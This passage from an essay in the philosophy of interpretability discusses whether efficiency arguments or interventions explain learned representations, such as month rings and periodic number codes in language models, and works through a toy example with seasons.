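Some explanations at the computational level show that a code is efficient for the signals it has to represent. For example, Olshausen and Field showed that small oriented stripes make a good sparse code for photographs of nature, which helps to explain why simple cells in the brain respond to similar patterns. They didn't describe how evolution or development produced those cells. In *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience*, Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that some efficiency explanations are non-causal. Craver and Povich group her with those who hold the counterfactual view.

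In artificial networks, we can fill this gap by studying training. For the simplified word2vec, we can derive how gradient descent reaches the leading eigenvectors, but for the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku we have only the efficiency argument.

Training doesn't always reach the code we would expect from such an argument. Small networks that memorised graphs could have fit the data equally well by storing the links in a lookup table. Training with Adam and with Muon produced different matrices that matched the same measurements. When several codes are equally good, efficiency can't explain why a network has one and not another.

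### Which variable does each experiment identify?

Interventionism suggests a way to read the experiments: change one variable, hold the others fixed, and see what changes in the geometry.

| Change | Effect on the geometry | Cause it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the entries for pairs of months | The ring stays | Other words that vary with the season |
| Replace each number in the text with a random one | The Fourier spikes stay, but a probe can't read the last digit | Number frequencies for the spikes, context for the readable digit |
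| Write six-digit sums in base 15 instead of base 10 | Probes read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10 | Notation |
| Train a Transformer with Muon instead of AdamW | The probe's score for the last digit rises from 72 to 85 | Optimizer |

The entries for pairs of months predict the ring, but the ring survives without them because the whole vocabulary varies with the season. They still contribute to it, since erasing the corresponding entries for the seasons shrank the ring in the example with added seasonal words. But an embedding with enough dimensions to copy the whole table would lose the ring without them, so whether they are a necessary cause depends on the number of dimensions.

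The spikes and the readable last digit in number representations have different causes. Fu and colleagues' experiment with random numbers shows that the spikes don't depend on how a number relates to the surrounding text, whereas the readable last digit does. If we ask only why networks have a periodic code for numbers, we confuse the two.

By Woodward's standard, the optimizer is as much a cause as the text is. Which cause we cite depends on the comparison we want to explain. Decimal notation explains why probes can read remainders modulo 5 and 10 instead of 3 and 15, while the optimizer explains why the score is 85 instead of 72. Andersen argues in *Complements, Not Competitors* that if we divide a question finely enough, we find closely related causal and non-causal explanations that complement one another. The months fit this account well, since the theorem explains why a symmetric table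 has waves as eigenvectors and the experiments explain why a particular network learned a ring.

None of the four changes in the table was designed to break a symmetry while leaving everything else alone. Brunner and colleagues came closer by moving their songs to one key, but this also pushed some chords out of the vocabulary. The four seasons show what a cleaner test would look like. Give both pairs of opposite seasons an entry of 0.3, with 1 for a season with itself and 0.5 for neighbours as before. The seasons then lie on a round ring of radius 0.59, and two changes are possible:

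- Raise the entry for winter and summer to 0.4 and lower the one for spring and autumn to 0.2. The average stays the same but the symmetry is gone. Winter and summer move in to 0.55, spring and autumn move out to 0.63, and the ring becomes an oval.
- Lower both entries to 0.2. The symmetry remains, and the ring stays round and grows to 0.63.

The seasons keep their order in both cases. In this example, the symmetry is a cause of the ring's roundness, and the kernel is a cause of its size.

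Researchers could run a similar test on real text by giving more weight to passages that mention January and July together and less to those that mention April and October together, then retraining the model. The deletion experiment suggests that changing only the months' own entries would have little effect in a model with relatively few dimensions. To turn the ring into a clear oval, researchers would probably also have to change how the other seasonal words are distributed over the year.
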